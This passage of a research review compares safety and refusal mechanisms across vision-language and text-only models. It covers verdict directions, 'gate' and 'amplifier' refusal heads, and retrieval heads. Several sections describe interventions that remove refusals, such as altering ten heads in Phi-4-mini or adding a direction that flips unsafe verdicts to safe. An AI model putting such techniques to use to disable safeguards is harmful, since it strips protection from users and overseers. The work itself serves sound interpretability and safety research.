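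| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 / 18 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 / 26 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 30 | 17 / 19 | 0.57 / 0.63 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 52 | 28 / 29 | 0.54 / 0.56 |

In Qwen2.5-VL, the relative depth of the handoff hardly changes between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and in Gemma-3 it changes only a little. The differences between families are larger. InternVL3-8B is close to the Qwen2.5-VL models, possibly because its language backbone also comes from Qwen2.5. For Muse-Glimmer-30B, there is less evidence for text than for images, because the model judged only 13 usable text pairs correctly.

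The handoff also comes later than most of the safety heads that the removal experiments found in descendants of Llama 2. Those heads may detect harmful words, whereas the handoff is where a finished verdict arrives. None of the eight models here descends from Llama 2, so the gap could also be due to a difference between lineages.

The pattern also appears for questions that aren't about safety. When the researchers asked about the edited detail instead, such as whether the traffic light is red, the handoff came at layers 44, 20 and 26 in the three main models, almost exactly where it came for safety questions. Earlier research on visual question answering had found three similar stages. The recurring depth is therefore good evidence that these VLMs answer questions about images in a similar way, but much weaker evidence that they share safety mechanisms.

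### Hazards that the models see and still miss

The three main models judged 78 unsafe images to be safe, but in 61 of those cases they correctly answered the plain question about the hazardous detail. Gemma-4-26B did the same in 25 of its 32 failures, and Muse-Glimmer-30B in 22 of 24. Most failures on SSU-Bench thus happen after the model has recognised the object or sign that makes the situation dangerous.

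The information seems to get lost between the image and the text that follows it. In missed hazards, the states at the edited region shifted towards "unsafe" as much as in correctly judged pairs, but the states in the text after the image shifted only 9% to 20% as much. When the model answered the plain question about the same pictures, the corresponding figure was 75% to 85%, so the text states can pick up the detail when the question is about it.

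To strengthen this step, the researchers calculated how far each image token would push the following text towards "unsafe" if the attention heads read only that token. They then multiplied the text's attention weights to the highest-scoring 10% of tokens by 32. This recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards, a total that excludes two of the 61 cases because the model had also misjudged the safe image in those. The best alternative, shifting the threshold for calling an input unsafe, recovered 18. The two methods newly flagged similar numbers of the 142 safe images as unsafe, 15 with the increased attention and 12 with the shifted threshold.

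The same settings worked in all three models, though unevenly, recovering 7 of 19 hazards in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 18 of 28 in InternVL3-8B and 7 of 12 in Gemma-3-12B. Applying the boost only in later layers recovered one hazard in total. This supports the tracing results, because strengthening attention should help only while information is still passing from the image to the text.

### One verdict direction for words and images

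At the handoff layer, the researchers averaged the difference between the final token's states for the safe and unsafe inputs of $N$ pairs:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{s} - a_i^{u}\right)$$

Adding this verdict direction to the final token of an unsafe input changes the answer to "safe", while random directions of the same length recover at most 5%. Removing the verdict direction from the five layers around the handoff leaves at most 28% of the gap between the two answers.

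Directions computed from text pairs and from image pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.92 in all three main models. That is about as high as the measurement allows, since directions from two random halves of the same kind of pair had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. A direction from image pairs also changes the verdict on text pairs, and vice versa. In Muse-Glimmer-30B, the similarity is somewhat lower, at 0.72 to 0.83. A shared direction may help explain why Li and colleagues found so few image safety neurons with a reliable effect, if evidence from images and text ends up in the same place.

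The direction could represent "Yes" rather than "safe". To check, the researchers reversed the instruction so that "Yes" meant unsafe. Adding the original direction still moved the answer towards safe in all 65 pairs for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and in 45 of 47 for Gemma-3-12B. InternVL3-8B rarely followed the reversed instruction, so this test provides little evidence about that model. The answer to the plain question about the image uses a different direction, whose cosine similarity with the verdict direction ranges from −0.46 to −0.03. Safety verdicts therefore share a route with other answers, but the final token represents them separately.

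### The same stages without the same heads

The study identifies individual attention heads but does not compare them between models. In the layers around the handoff, the researchers blocked one head at a time from carrying information from the text to the final token, and kept the 20 heads with the largest effect. They chose the heads using half of the pairs and tested them on the other half. For text pairs, blocking the 20 heads removed 33% to 59% of the gap between the safe and unsafe answers, compared with 2% to 9% for 20 random heads from the same layers.

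This step seems to be more concentrated in some models than in others. In InternVL3-8B, the 20 heads account for at least 95% of the effect of blocking all 112 heads in those layers. In Gemma-3-12B, they account for only about half, even though they make up a larger share of the heads (20 of 96). Part of that difference could be noise, since the ranking was least reliable in Gemma-3-12B.

Two models can therefore go through the same sequence of stages, and each have a verdict direction, while different heads carry the verdict. One model might pass it to the final token through five strong heads and another through 60 weak ones. Patching whole positions would show the same three stages in both models, and each group of heads could write along a single direction. This would be weak universality, and an auditor could not use it to identify which heads to monitor in a new model.

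The study doesn't report a test of whether these 20 heads are specific to safety. They might carry the answer to any yes-or-no question about an image. Blocking them while the model answers the plain questions would show how far they specialise. Ranking the heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the same way would also allow a comparison by head number with InternVL3-8B, since both have 28 layers and descend from Qwen2.5.

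### Judging a situation and refusing a request

Calling a situation unsafe when asked is a different task from declining a harmful request. To test whether the two are connected, the researchers removed the safety instruction and let the three main models respond normally to the requests in the image pairs. Pushing the models' states towards "unsafe" raised the share of answers that warned of a risk from 44% to 63% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, from 42% to 60% in InternVL3-8B and from 53% to 82% in Gemma-3-12B. Random directions gave 46% to 48%. The direction therefore affects ordinary answers too, but most of these requests call for a warning rather than a refusal, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction makes a model refuse to help with a crime.

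Refusals can also change when the evidence of harm stays the same. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attached a plain white image to harmful requests and to harmless ones that sound risky. It tested 17 VLMs, five of them both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 22 settings. The blank image made the model refuse more in 10 settings and less in seven. Qwen3-VL-2B, for instance, refused 40% of the harmless requests without the image and 74% with it. In most settings the image came after the request, so it couldn't affect how the model processed the request's words.

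Zhang and colleagues say this disproves Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends mainly on the text, but the results are easier to reconcile than that suggests. Li and colleagues tested plainly harmful questions, and an image can more easily change the decision on a borderline request. Adding the blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate from 97% to 98.5% on the harmful requests and from 50% to 78% on the harmless ones.

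The internal signs of this shift differed between models. In three of five VLMs, a refusal signal at the last input token moved in the same direction as the refusals, but in the other two, the signal didn't change even though refusals did. Each group included a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B. With a blank image, one version refused less and its signal fell, while the other refused more and its signal didn't change. Further training can evidently change how an image affects refusal, even between versions of the same model.

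### Text refusal directions applied to images

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) tested refusal more directly in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. They computed a refusal direction from text-only requests in each of five VLMs, then used it to try to strengthen refusals when the models were asked to describe unsafe images. This worked to some extent in every model, but only after a correction.

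Images could push a model's state along the text refusal direction whether or not they showed anything unsafe, so strengthening that component made some models refuse harmless pictures. D'Incà and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the average state for randomly coloured images, which contain nothing to refuse. The table gives refusal rates in per cent.

| Model | Unsafe images, before → after | Safe images, after | Safe images, after, without the correction |
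|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 → 68.1 | 7.3 | 99.2 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 10.3 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 2.2 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.6 | 5.3 |

These rates count only stock refusal phrases, but on a second benchmark a separate safety classifier also rated more of the responses as safe for all five models.

A text refusal direction is useful for images in all five models, but the best layer for intervening varied widely, and the side effects also differed. In an early test with a fixed intervention strength, refusals of unsafe images peaked at layer 31 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B and at layer 16 of 36 in Qwen3-VL 8B, relative depths of about 0.9 and 0.4. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro stayed essentially the same in four models but fell from 35.6% to 24.5% in Qwen3.5 9B.

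### What failed to carry over between architectures

*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) compared several such directions at three depths in each of five VLMs, for 15 combinations of model and layer. One candidate was the image shift, the average change in a model's state when a harmless image accompanies the request. In 13 of the 15 combinations, subtracting it restored refusals of harmful requests significantly better than subtracting a random direction of the same size. The average gain was 41 percentage points when refusals were counted by stock refusal phrases at the start of the response, but only eight when a language model judged the responses, partly because the judge already counted most of the original responses as refusals.

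No candidate direction was best everywhere. A direction meant to capture what jailbreak images add beyond harmless ones raised refusals from 21% to 90% at a late layer of Qwen2-VL-2B, but lowered them from 26% to 17% at an early layer of Pixtral-12B. Yin and colleagues also compared how much each candidate reduced accuracy, but those figures look unreliable because two different directions have identical accuracies in all 15 combinations, on both sets of questions.

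More consistently, the text refusal direction partly overlapped with the image shift in all 15 combinations of model and layer, with an average cosine similarity of 0.35. The three layers from each model are not independent tests, so this is better read as agreement among five models.

In these models, the image shift pointed away from refusal, whereas D'Incà and colleagues found that images could push states towards it. Both findings could be right, since a blank image makes some VLMs stricter and others looser. The choice of requests may also contribute to the difference. Yin and colleagues used only requests that the model refused as plain text, so adding an image could not increase refusals.

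In a direct test, the image shift did not transfer between models. LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B both have residual streams with 5,120 entries, so the shift from one could be applied to the other. The two models' shift directions were nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities of at most 0.04. At layer 20 of Pixtral-12B, subtracting its own direction raised the refusal rate from 15% to 75%, while subtracting LLaVA's resulted in a rate of 10%. Each test used only 20 requests, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

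Separately trained networks can represent the same information in different coordinates, so this failure doesn't show that the two models handle images differently. This also explains how every model researchers have tested can have a verdict direction that doesn't work in the others. A fairer test would first use harmless inputs to fit a linear map from one model's residual stream to the other's, then use that map to transfer the safety direction.

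## Refusal heads in text-only models from 2B to 72B parameters

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) is the widest head-by-head comparison across model families and sizes so far. It covers 12 text-only models from six developers, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Frank ran four tests on Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, and a shorter screen on the other nine. In the first three, Frank describes a "gate" head that responds to sensitive content and "amplifier" heads in later layers that strengthen the resulting signal towards refusal.

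The prompts for Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B are harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one of the same structure. The prompts for Qwen3-8B are 120 questions about Chinese politics, each paired with a similar question about somewhere else. For example, a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 is paired with one about the Berlin Wall in 1989. The Qwen3-8B gate is therefore, strictly speaking, a censorship head, and it may or may not help the model refuse harmful requests.

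### Four tests for a head

Output attribution measures how strongly a head pushes directly towards the wording of a refusal. Frank defines a direction $d$ that points from the first word of an ordinary answer towards a set of refusal words, and computes

$$\Delta A_h = \tilde{x}_h^{\,s} \cdot d \;-\; \tilde{x}_h^{\,c} \cdot d$$

where $\tilde{x}_h$ is what head $h$ adds to the residual stream at the last prompt position, rescaled as the model's final layer would rescale it. The letters $s$ and $c$ stand for the sensitive prompt and its harmless control. Nothing in the model changes during this test, so it misses heads that work by influencing other heads.

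Directional intervention changes the part of a head's activation $z$ that carries the sensitive-content signal. If $q_h$ is the direction of that part, the new activation is

$$z' = z - 5\,(z \cdot q_h)\,q_h$$

A factor of 1 would erase the signal, but a factor of 5 reverses it and makes it four times as strong. The test therefore measures the effect of strongly reversing a head's signal, which can differ from the effect of removing the head.

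The effect is how much better the model then predicts the control answer after the sensitive prompt, measured in nats per token. An improvement of one nat per token makes each token of that answer about 2.7 times as likely on average.

Activation interchange is a form of activation patching that copies one head's activations between the two prompts at every position they share. Let $\ell(s)$ and $\ell(c)$ be the average prediction error on the control answer after the sensitive and the control prompt. Necessity and sufficiency are then

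$$N_h = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)} \qquad S_h = \frac{\ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}$$

with the top and bottom of each fraction averaged over all prompt pairs. If the errors are 3.0 and 1.0, and giving the head its control activation lowers the 3.0 to 2.9, the head's necessity is 5%. A head with both necessity and sufficiency is a candidate gate. One with necessity but little sufficiency is a candidate amplifier.

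Knockout sets the gate's output to zero and recomputes the output attribution of selected later heads. If those heads then push less towards refusal, they depend on the gate.

### Gates near the middle of three models

In the table, L17.H17 means head 17 in layer 17. The layer and head counts come from the developers' reports, *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemma 2* (2024).

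| Model | Layers × heads | Gate | Relative depth | Necessity | Selected later heads weakened by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 × 32 | L17.H17 | 0.47 | 1.1% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 32 × 24 | L13.H7 | 0.41 | 3.4% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 × 8 | L13.H2 | 0.50 | 8.4% | 2 of 3 |

Frank gives the depth of Phi-4-mini's gate as 33%, but layer 13 of 32 is 41%. This correction puts the three gates even closer together. Three layers picked at random would fall within a range this narrow only about 2.5% of the time. This seems to give the depth claim some support, but the nine other models weaken it considerably.

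The knockout results only moderately support the idea that the gate influences later heads. In Qwen3-8B, knocking out the gate weakened five of the six later heads and strengthened the sixth, but the confidence intervals for two of the five only just exclude zero. On a subset of 20 prompt pairs, knocking out the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, while knocking out each of ten random heads at similar depths weakened them by an average of 3.9%. The most influential random head weakened them by 7.7%.

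In Gemma-2-2B, Frank also measured two heads in layers before the gate, whose outputs cannot change when the gate is knocked out. Their attribution still shifted by up to 0.001, probably because removing any head changes how the final layer rescales everything else. The two later heads that weakened changed by 0.005 and 0.010, so this artefact probably doesn't explain their changes.

The name "gate" overstates these heads' effects, which are small. Replacing the activation of Qwen3-8B's gate closes about 1% of the gap between the sensitive and the control prompt, and even in Gemma-2-2B, replacing the gate's activation closes less than a tenth. On another internal measure, the most important MLP layers in Qwen3-8B have larger effects than the gate.

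### How the tests disagree in Qwen3-8B

The gate head ranks 292nd of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads by output attribution, and its rank stayed between 277th and 314th when Frank varied the definition of the refusal direction. It ranks first by interchange and in the top ten by directional intervention, where an amplifier head, L22.H7, ranks first.

These rankings can all be right, because a head can trigger other heads without writing much along the refusal direction itself. Ranking heads by how strongly they write along that direction, as Huang and colleagues did in Llama 2, would probably miss such a head.

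The gate's first place also depends on which heads were tested. Interchange covered only the ten heads that did best under directional intervention in an earlier set of 24 prompt pairs, and any of the 1,142 untested heads could have a larger effect than the gate. None of 10,000 random reshufflings of the data produced a score as high as the gate's, so its effect on these prompts is very unlikely to be noise.

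The main amplifiers are fairly stable. The same three heads ranked highest with 24, 32 and 120 prompt pairs, whereas the heads ranked 7th to 20th varied with the prompts. An earlier version of the paper reports that the gate attends mostly to the sensitive word on political questions and to punctuation on the controls. It also reports that the amplifiers attend to formatting and position tokens, which suggests that they don't process the content again.

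### Nine more models

The remaining nine models were analyzed with output attribution, directional intervention and interchange, but not knockout. The table gives each model's best gate candidate and the head with the largest effect under directional intervention.

| Model | Gate candidate | Necessity | Strongest head under directional intervention | Effect (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
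| Llama-3.2-3B | L27.H1 | 3.0% | L23.H15 | 0.039 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | L25.H1 | 2.4% | L18.H15 | 0.906 |
| Mistral-7B | L31.H22 | 1.0% | L31.H25 | 0.015 |
| Gemma-2-9B | L38.H14 | 1.9% | L24.H7 | 0.129 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | L19.H23 | 4.7% | L19.H23 | 0.110 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | L38.H25 | 2.6% | L24.H15 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3-32B | L56.H3 | 3.2% | L56.H3 | 0.105 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | L26.H40 | 2.0% | L23.H48 | 0.382 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | L79.H11 | 1.3% | L77.H5 | 0.016 |

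Every model has a gate candidate because the screen picks the tested head with the highest sum of necessity and sufficiency, without requiring both to be positive. In Llama-3.3-70B, the selected head's sufficiency is slightly negative, so it isn't a gate by Frank's definition. Frank writes that the nine screens "do not prove head-level homology", meaning that the heads found in different models may not be counterparts of one another. That seems right, because the screens show only that at least one head in each model has a measurable effect, not that all 12 models contain the same mechanism.

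The candidates' locations also vary too much to support the depth claim. Their relative depths range from 0.33 in Llama-3.3-70B to 0.99 in Qwen2.5-72B, and some locations depend heavily on the procedure. Llama-3.2-3B's candidate was L13.H18 with 16 prompt pairs and L27.H1 with 120. In Llama-3.3-70B, the usual screen yielded L77.H47 (relative depth 0.96, necessity 1.3%). A different screen yielded L26.H40, which had a higher necessity and replaced L77.H47 as the candidate.

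Head numbers do not carry over between generations of the same family either. The earlier version of the paper reports that the top 20 heads of different Qwen generations had at most two in common. Two random lists of 20 from 1,152 heads would share 0.35 heads on average, so this overlap is not far from chance. Such low overlap would be expected if each generation started from new random weights, so models with the same brand name do not necessarily share a lineage.

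### Single heads matter less in the larger model of each pair

In all four pairs of models from the same generation, the strongest effect of any single head under directional intervention was smaller in the larger model.

| Pair | Strongest single-head effect (nats per token) | Necessity of the gate candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B → 9B | 1.015 → 0.129 | 8.4% → 1.9% |
| Phi-4, 3.8B → 14B | 1.422 → 0.083 | 3.4% → 2.6% |
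| Qwen3, 8B → 32B | 0.137 → 0.105 | 1.1% → 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B → 72B | 0.906 → 0.016 | 2.4% → 1.3% |

The measured effect of a single head fell by a factor of 8 from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, which suggests that larger models spread refusal over more heads. Some of this decline would be expected from the number of heads alone. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads and Gemma-2-9B has 672, so single-head effects would fall by a factor of about 3 if each head's share shrank in proportion.

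But necessity changed less consistently. It fell in three pairs, by less than half in two of them, and nearly tripled in Qwen3. Necessity is relative to the gap between the two prompts in each model, so it is easier to compare across models than nats per token. The absolute effects could have shrunk partly because this gap was smaller in the larger models.

Outside the pairs, size doesn't predict the strongest effect well. The strongest effect in Llama-3.3-70B is about ten times that in Llama-3.2-3B, and Mistral-7B has the smallest of all 12 models. The models within a pair also differ in more than size. For example, Google DeepMind trained Gemma-2-2B on 2 trillion tokens and Gemma-2-9B on 8 trillion, according to *Gemma 2*. Even if size had no influence, all four pairs would differ in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The trend is plausible, but four pairs don't establish it.

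The gate candidate is also later in the larger model of every pair. Its relative depth rises from 0.50 to 0.90 in Gemma-2, from 0.47 to 0.88 in Qwen3 and from 0.89 to 0.99 in Qwen2.5. In Phi-4, it moves from layer 13 to layer 38. By contrast, the layer where a safety verdict reaches the final token stayed at nearly the same relative depth in Qwen2.5-VL models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. These results are compatible because the first concerns a single head and the second concerns the whole residual stream.

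In a preliminary comparison, *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) found more heads responsive to harmful requests in Llama-3-70B than in Llama-3-8B, but they made up a smaller share of the heads analysed. Using the same cut-off for both models, it classed 80 of 416 heads (19%) as responsive in the 8B model and 200 of 1,728 (12%) in the 70B model.

### What happens to the refusals themselves

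All the measurements so far concern probabilities and internal signals. Frank also changed different groups of heads in Phi-4-mini and generated its responses to 120 harmful requests. Two people who didn't know which heads had been changed judged 33 responses per condition, and a third settled the four disagreements.

| Heads changed in Phi-4-mini | Responses that refused |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
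| The gate, L13.H7 | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
| Top ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| An older, mixed group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

Changing the gate had almost no effect on refusals, and changing a group of heads in its layer had little. With 33 responses per condition, the true effect of changing only the gate could be anything from a 15-point drop in refusals to a small rise. But for this head and this intervention, the data rule out an effect as large as the one Zhou and colleagues found with Ships in Llama-2-7b-chat, where neutralising a single head made the model answer most harmful requests.

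Changing ten heads across several layers of Phi-4-mini switched 11 responses from refusal to non-refusal, out of 15 requests tested both with and without the change. No responses switched the other way. The ten heads are 1.3% of the model's 768, so a small minority of heads can control most refusals in this model.

The six conditions include no random group of ten heads, and the labels don't distinguish a harmful answer from a confused one. The 26-head group had a smaller effect than the ten-head group, possibly because it included heads that work against refusal.

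The result doesn't extend to Gemma-2-2B. Changing all the selected groups of heads together lowered its refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, as counted by an automatic check. Gemma-2-2B had the highest gate necessity of the 12 models, so a clear internal effect doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour.

By the automatic labels, the unmodified Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of the 120 political questions, eight of them about Tiananmen Square, which leaves little refusal to study. It answered most of the others, sometimes with a slant. Raters also disagreed about what counts as a refusal. In a separate run, one marked 22 of the model's 120 answers as refusals and another marked 44. It is therefore still unknown whether the best-studied of the 12 gates affects what its model writes.

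Frank also tested whether an internal signal could replace behavioural measurements in Phi-4-mini. Across 96 responses, changes in the signal correlated with refusal at 0.43, but the correlation fell to −0.09 after Frank removed the differences between conditions. The signal could help identify which groups of heads matter, but it didn't predict which requests the model would stop refusing. Most conditions had too little variation for a firm conclusion, but the result is still a good reason to distrust comparisons of safety heads that rely only on internal scores.

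### Late heads in Llama and Qwen, earlier heads in Gemma

Son and colleagues compared depth in a more controlled way, by running one test on three model families with the same prompts. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions. One set might ask for the phone number of a fictional character, a private neighbour, a national library and a building's management office. A model should refuse the first because there is no answer, refuse the second for privacy reasons, and answer the other two.

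They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, and trained each further with the same two-stage procedure, so that differences in how the developers had taught refusal would matter less. They then computed a separate refusal direction for each kind of refusal. The two directions were fairly similar in all the models, with peak cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79. The direction halfway between them represents what the two kinds of refusal have in common:

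$$\hat{d}_{\text{common}} = \frac{\hat{d}_K + \hat{d}_S}{\lVert \hat{d}_K + \hat{d}_S \rVert}$$

where $\hat{d}_K$ is the direction for refusals due to missing knowledge and $\hat{d}_S$ the one for safety refusals, both scaled to length one.

The researchers then looked for the five heads in each model that contribute most to this common direction. These heads are concentrated at a relative depth of 0.80 or more in Llama and Qwen, and lie between 0.12 and 0.60 in Gemma. In all three models, removing the five heads weakened the common signal more than removing random heads did. Copying the five heads' activations into the model's processing of questions it had answered strengthened the signal more than copying those of random heads. Both experiments measured the signal rather than refusals.

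This counts against the claim that safety heads sit at a similar relative depth in every family. The knowledge and safety directions are most alike at relative depths of 0.25 to 0.50, well before the top heads in Llama and Qwen. Those heads must therefore be reinforcing a refusal signal that earlier components created, and they are unlikely to be where the model recognises harm.

The other complication is specific to Gemma, whose layers rescale the combined output of their heads before adding it to the residual stream, as *Gemma 2* describes. Llama and Qwen models add the output without rescaling it. Son and colleagues describe their score as using each head's output before the heads are summed, so a Gemma head with a large score could contribute relatively little to the residual stream. This may account for part of the difference in depth.

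Both studies cover Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, although Son and colleagues trained their copies further. In Gemma, Frank's strongest head under directional intervention has a relative depth of 0.57, inside Son and colleagues' range for that model, but the gate candidate is far outside it at 0.90. In Qwen, the gate candidate is inside the Qwen range at 0.89, and the strongest head under directional intervention is outside it at 0.64. Whether Frank's heads fall inside Son and colleagues' ranges therefore depends about as much on the test as on the model.

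### What may not carry over to vision-language models

The most direct link to VLMs is Phi-4-Multimodal, which has the same language backbone as Phi-4-mini, according to *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report*. L13.H7 and the ten heads that controlled refusal in Phi-4-mini therefore have counterparts in a VLM. Testing those counterparts would show whether they still affect refusal of text requests after vision is added, and whether they affect refusal when the harm is in an image. A positive result would be evidence that the heads' role in refusal carries over within this one lineage.

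The image case is more doubtful. If a gate works by attending to a sensitive word, it will find no such word in a picture of a hazard. In the VLMs that missed hazards on SSU-Bench, information about the hazard usually got lost between the image and the text after it, so a gate that attends to the text would have had little to detect. However, Li and colleagues found that some neurons identified using text requests also affect refusals of harmful images, so refusing these images may still involve some of the same heads.

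Son and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, which both accept images, and found the same similarity between knowledge and safety refusals. But they used only text questions and didn't rank the heads of either model.

Some methods also need adapting for models whose attention heads share keys and values. Each head in Llama 2 7B has its own keys and values, but four heads share each set in Qwen3-8B, three in Phi-4-mini and two in Gemma-2-2B. A test that shrinks a key or value matrix, as Ships can, would therefore neutralise several heads at once in a VLM built on a backbone with shared sets. Interchange avoids this problem because it replaces the output of one head at a time.

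## Other specialised heads in vision-language models

Studies of other specialised heads provide a standard for judging the evidence on safety heads. Researchers have traced some of these heads from a language model into the VLM built on it, and have searched for others in several VLM families. The most detailed study is of retrieval heads, which find the relevant passage or picture in a long input.

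### Finding one item in a long mixture of text and images

Researchers first identified retrieval heads in text-only models by looking for heads that copy an answer word by word from a long document. That test fails when the answer is in a picture, because there are no words to copy, so *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) measures attention instead. The researchers gave six VLMs long mixtures of web text and images containing one relevant item, the needle, and asked a question about it. The models were Qwen2.5-VL (7B and 32B), Qwen3-VL (8B and 32B) and Gemma 3 (12B and 27B).

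The score of head $h$ on example $x$ is the attention that the question pays to the needle:

$$S_h(x) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t \in q}\ \sum_{j \in G} A^{h}_{t \to j}$$

Here $q$ is the set of question tokens, $G$ is the set of needle tokens, and $A^h_{t \to j}$ is the attention weight from token $t$ to token $j$ in head $h$. If a question has two tokens, and the total attention weight on the needle is 0.5 from one and 0.3 from the other, the score is their mean, 0.4.

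Some heads attend to certain positions whatever the question is. To correct for this, the researchers replaced the question with "N/A", computed the score again and subtracted it:

$$S_h^{\text{cal}}(x) = S_h(x) - S_h^{\text{null}}(x)$$

Each head's score with the empty question is subtracted from its score with the real question, so a head that scores 0.4 with the real question and 0.3 with the empty one ends up with 0.1. The wording of the empty question hardly matters. When "N/A" was replaced with each of four alternatives, at least 57 of the top 58 image-retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B stayed the same.

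Across the six models and four versions of the task, 4.4% to 10.2% of heads accounted for half of the total positive score. This supports a claim about the share of heads better than a fixed-length list does, because the data determine the number of heads counted. But the score measures where heads attend, which may differ from how much they affect the answer.

### What the random controls reveal

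To measure that effect, the researchers set the attention weights of the top 5% of heads (58 of 1,152 in Qwen3-VL-8B) to zero.

| Heads masked in Qwen3-VL-8B | Accuracy on image retrieval |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| 58 random heads | 35.7% |
| 58 random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads | 22.8% |
| 58 image-retrieval heads | 0.0% |

The retrieval heads clearly matter more than the others. But masking random heads in the same layers removes 32 points, more than half of the 55 lost by masking retrieval heads. This is a reason for caution about the ablations in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, which reports no random control.

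Li, Wang and colleagues also blocked only the paths from the needle to the question and the answer, leaving the rest of each head intact. Accuracy fell from 100% to 20.6% for text and from 55% to zero for images. The heads therefore matter because they carry information from the needle, and broken output is unlikely to explain most of the drop.

Retrieval heads also matter outside the artificial task. Masking them lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on questions about long documents from 48.2% to 5.7%, while masking random heads lowered it to 32.2%. On questions about slides, the score fell from 71.2% to 8.9% with retrieval heads masked and to 52.6% with random heads masked. On four multimodal reasoning benchmarks, masking retrieval heads lowered accuracy by an average of 24 points when the model answered directly and 39 points when it reasoned step by step.

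Because retrieval heads affect so many tasks, researchers could mistake them for safety heads in a removal test. Without them, a model may fail to find the harmful phrase in a picture and therefore not refuse. The test could also overcount refusals, because the masked model sometimes replied that it had too little information, and a keyword count might treat that reply as a refusal. Researchers could check for these errors by ranking the heads of one VLM with both a retrieval test and a safety test.

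Most of this causal evidence comes from Qwen3-VL-8B. For the other five models, the study mainly shows that a small group of heads attends strongly to the needle.

### Retrieval heads inherited from the language backbone

Qwen3-VL-8B is built from the text-only model Qwen3-8B, and both have 36 layers of 32 heads. Li, Wang and colleagues ranked the heads of both models on text questions. Of Qwen3-VL-8B's top 58 text-retrieval heads, 46 were also in Qwen3-8B's top 58, at the same layer and head number. Two random lists of 58 heads would share about three.

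The heads' tendency to cluster in certain layers can't explain this, because even two lists drawn entirely from the same ten layers would share only about 11 heads by chance. A perfect match would also be unrealistic, because the ranking is slightly noisy. When the researchers ranked text-retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B on separate samples, the lists shared about 95% of their heads, or 55 of 58. The VLM has therefore kept most of the retrieval heads that this kind of test could match.

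This is the best evidence so far for the address claim within a lineage. It doesn't conflict with the low overlap Frank found between Qwen generations, because each generation may have started from new random weights.

In Gemma 3 12B, 34 of the top 39 text-retrieval heads were the same before and after instruction tuning. The overlap expected by chance is higher here because the researchers searched only the layers that can attend to the whole input, which are one in six. Two random lists of 39 from the 128 heads in those layers would share about 12, still far fewer than 34. Both versions of the model accept images, so the result shows the effect of instruction tuning, not of adding vision.

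Nobody can rank image-retrieval heads in a text-only parent, so their origin is harder to establish. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* provides some indirect evidence by comparing LLaVA-More with its parent, Llama 3.1 8B, using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state into many separate features. At text positions, the features stayed closely aligned with those of the language model in every layer. At image positions, many features in the early layers pointed in very different directions, and alignment appeared only in later layers. These results support the idea that vision training leaves text processing largely in place, but they make inheritance less certain for heads that read images.

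### One model, several lists of retrieval heads

Even within one model, the top-ranked retrieval heads change with input length. On average across the six VLMs, 71% of the top text-retrieval heads at 8,000 tokens were still in the top 5% at 128,000 tokens, compared with 60% of the top image-retrieval heads.

The depth of the heads also changed with input length. In Qwen3-VL-32B, the image-retrieval heads listed only for short inputs had an average layer of 33, and those listed only for long inputs had an average layer of 52. The model has 64 layers, so the relative depths are about 0.52 and 0.82. Two studies of safety heads could therefore disagree about depth because one used longer prompts.

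The model may use the same mechanism for short and long inputs even if the lists of heads found with each only partly match. Masking the heads found with short inputs lowered accuracy on the longest inputs to 9.1% for text and zero for images. Masking the heads found with long inputs lowered accuracy on short inputs to zero for both text and images. Masking the heads common to both lists may account for most of these drops.

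The lists for text and image retrieval shared 51% of their heads on average, with comparisons ranging from 18% to 64%. When the needle was a picture of the words instead of text, 79% of the heads matched those for ordinary text, so an image's content evidently affects which heads are used, as well as its format.

In MM-SafetyBench, a harmful phrase appears as text in the picture. Safety heads found with such images may largely be heads that process words, and they may not respond to a photograph of something dangerous. A comparison between two VLMs would need to use the same kind of image for both.

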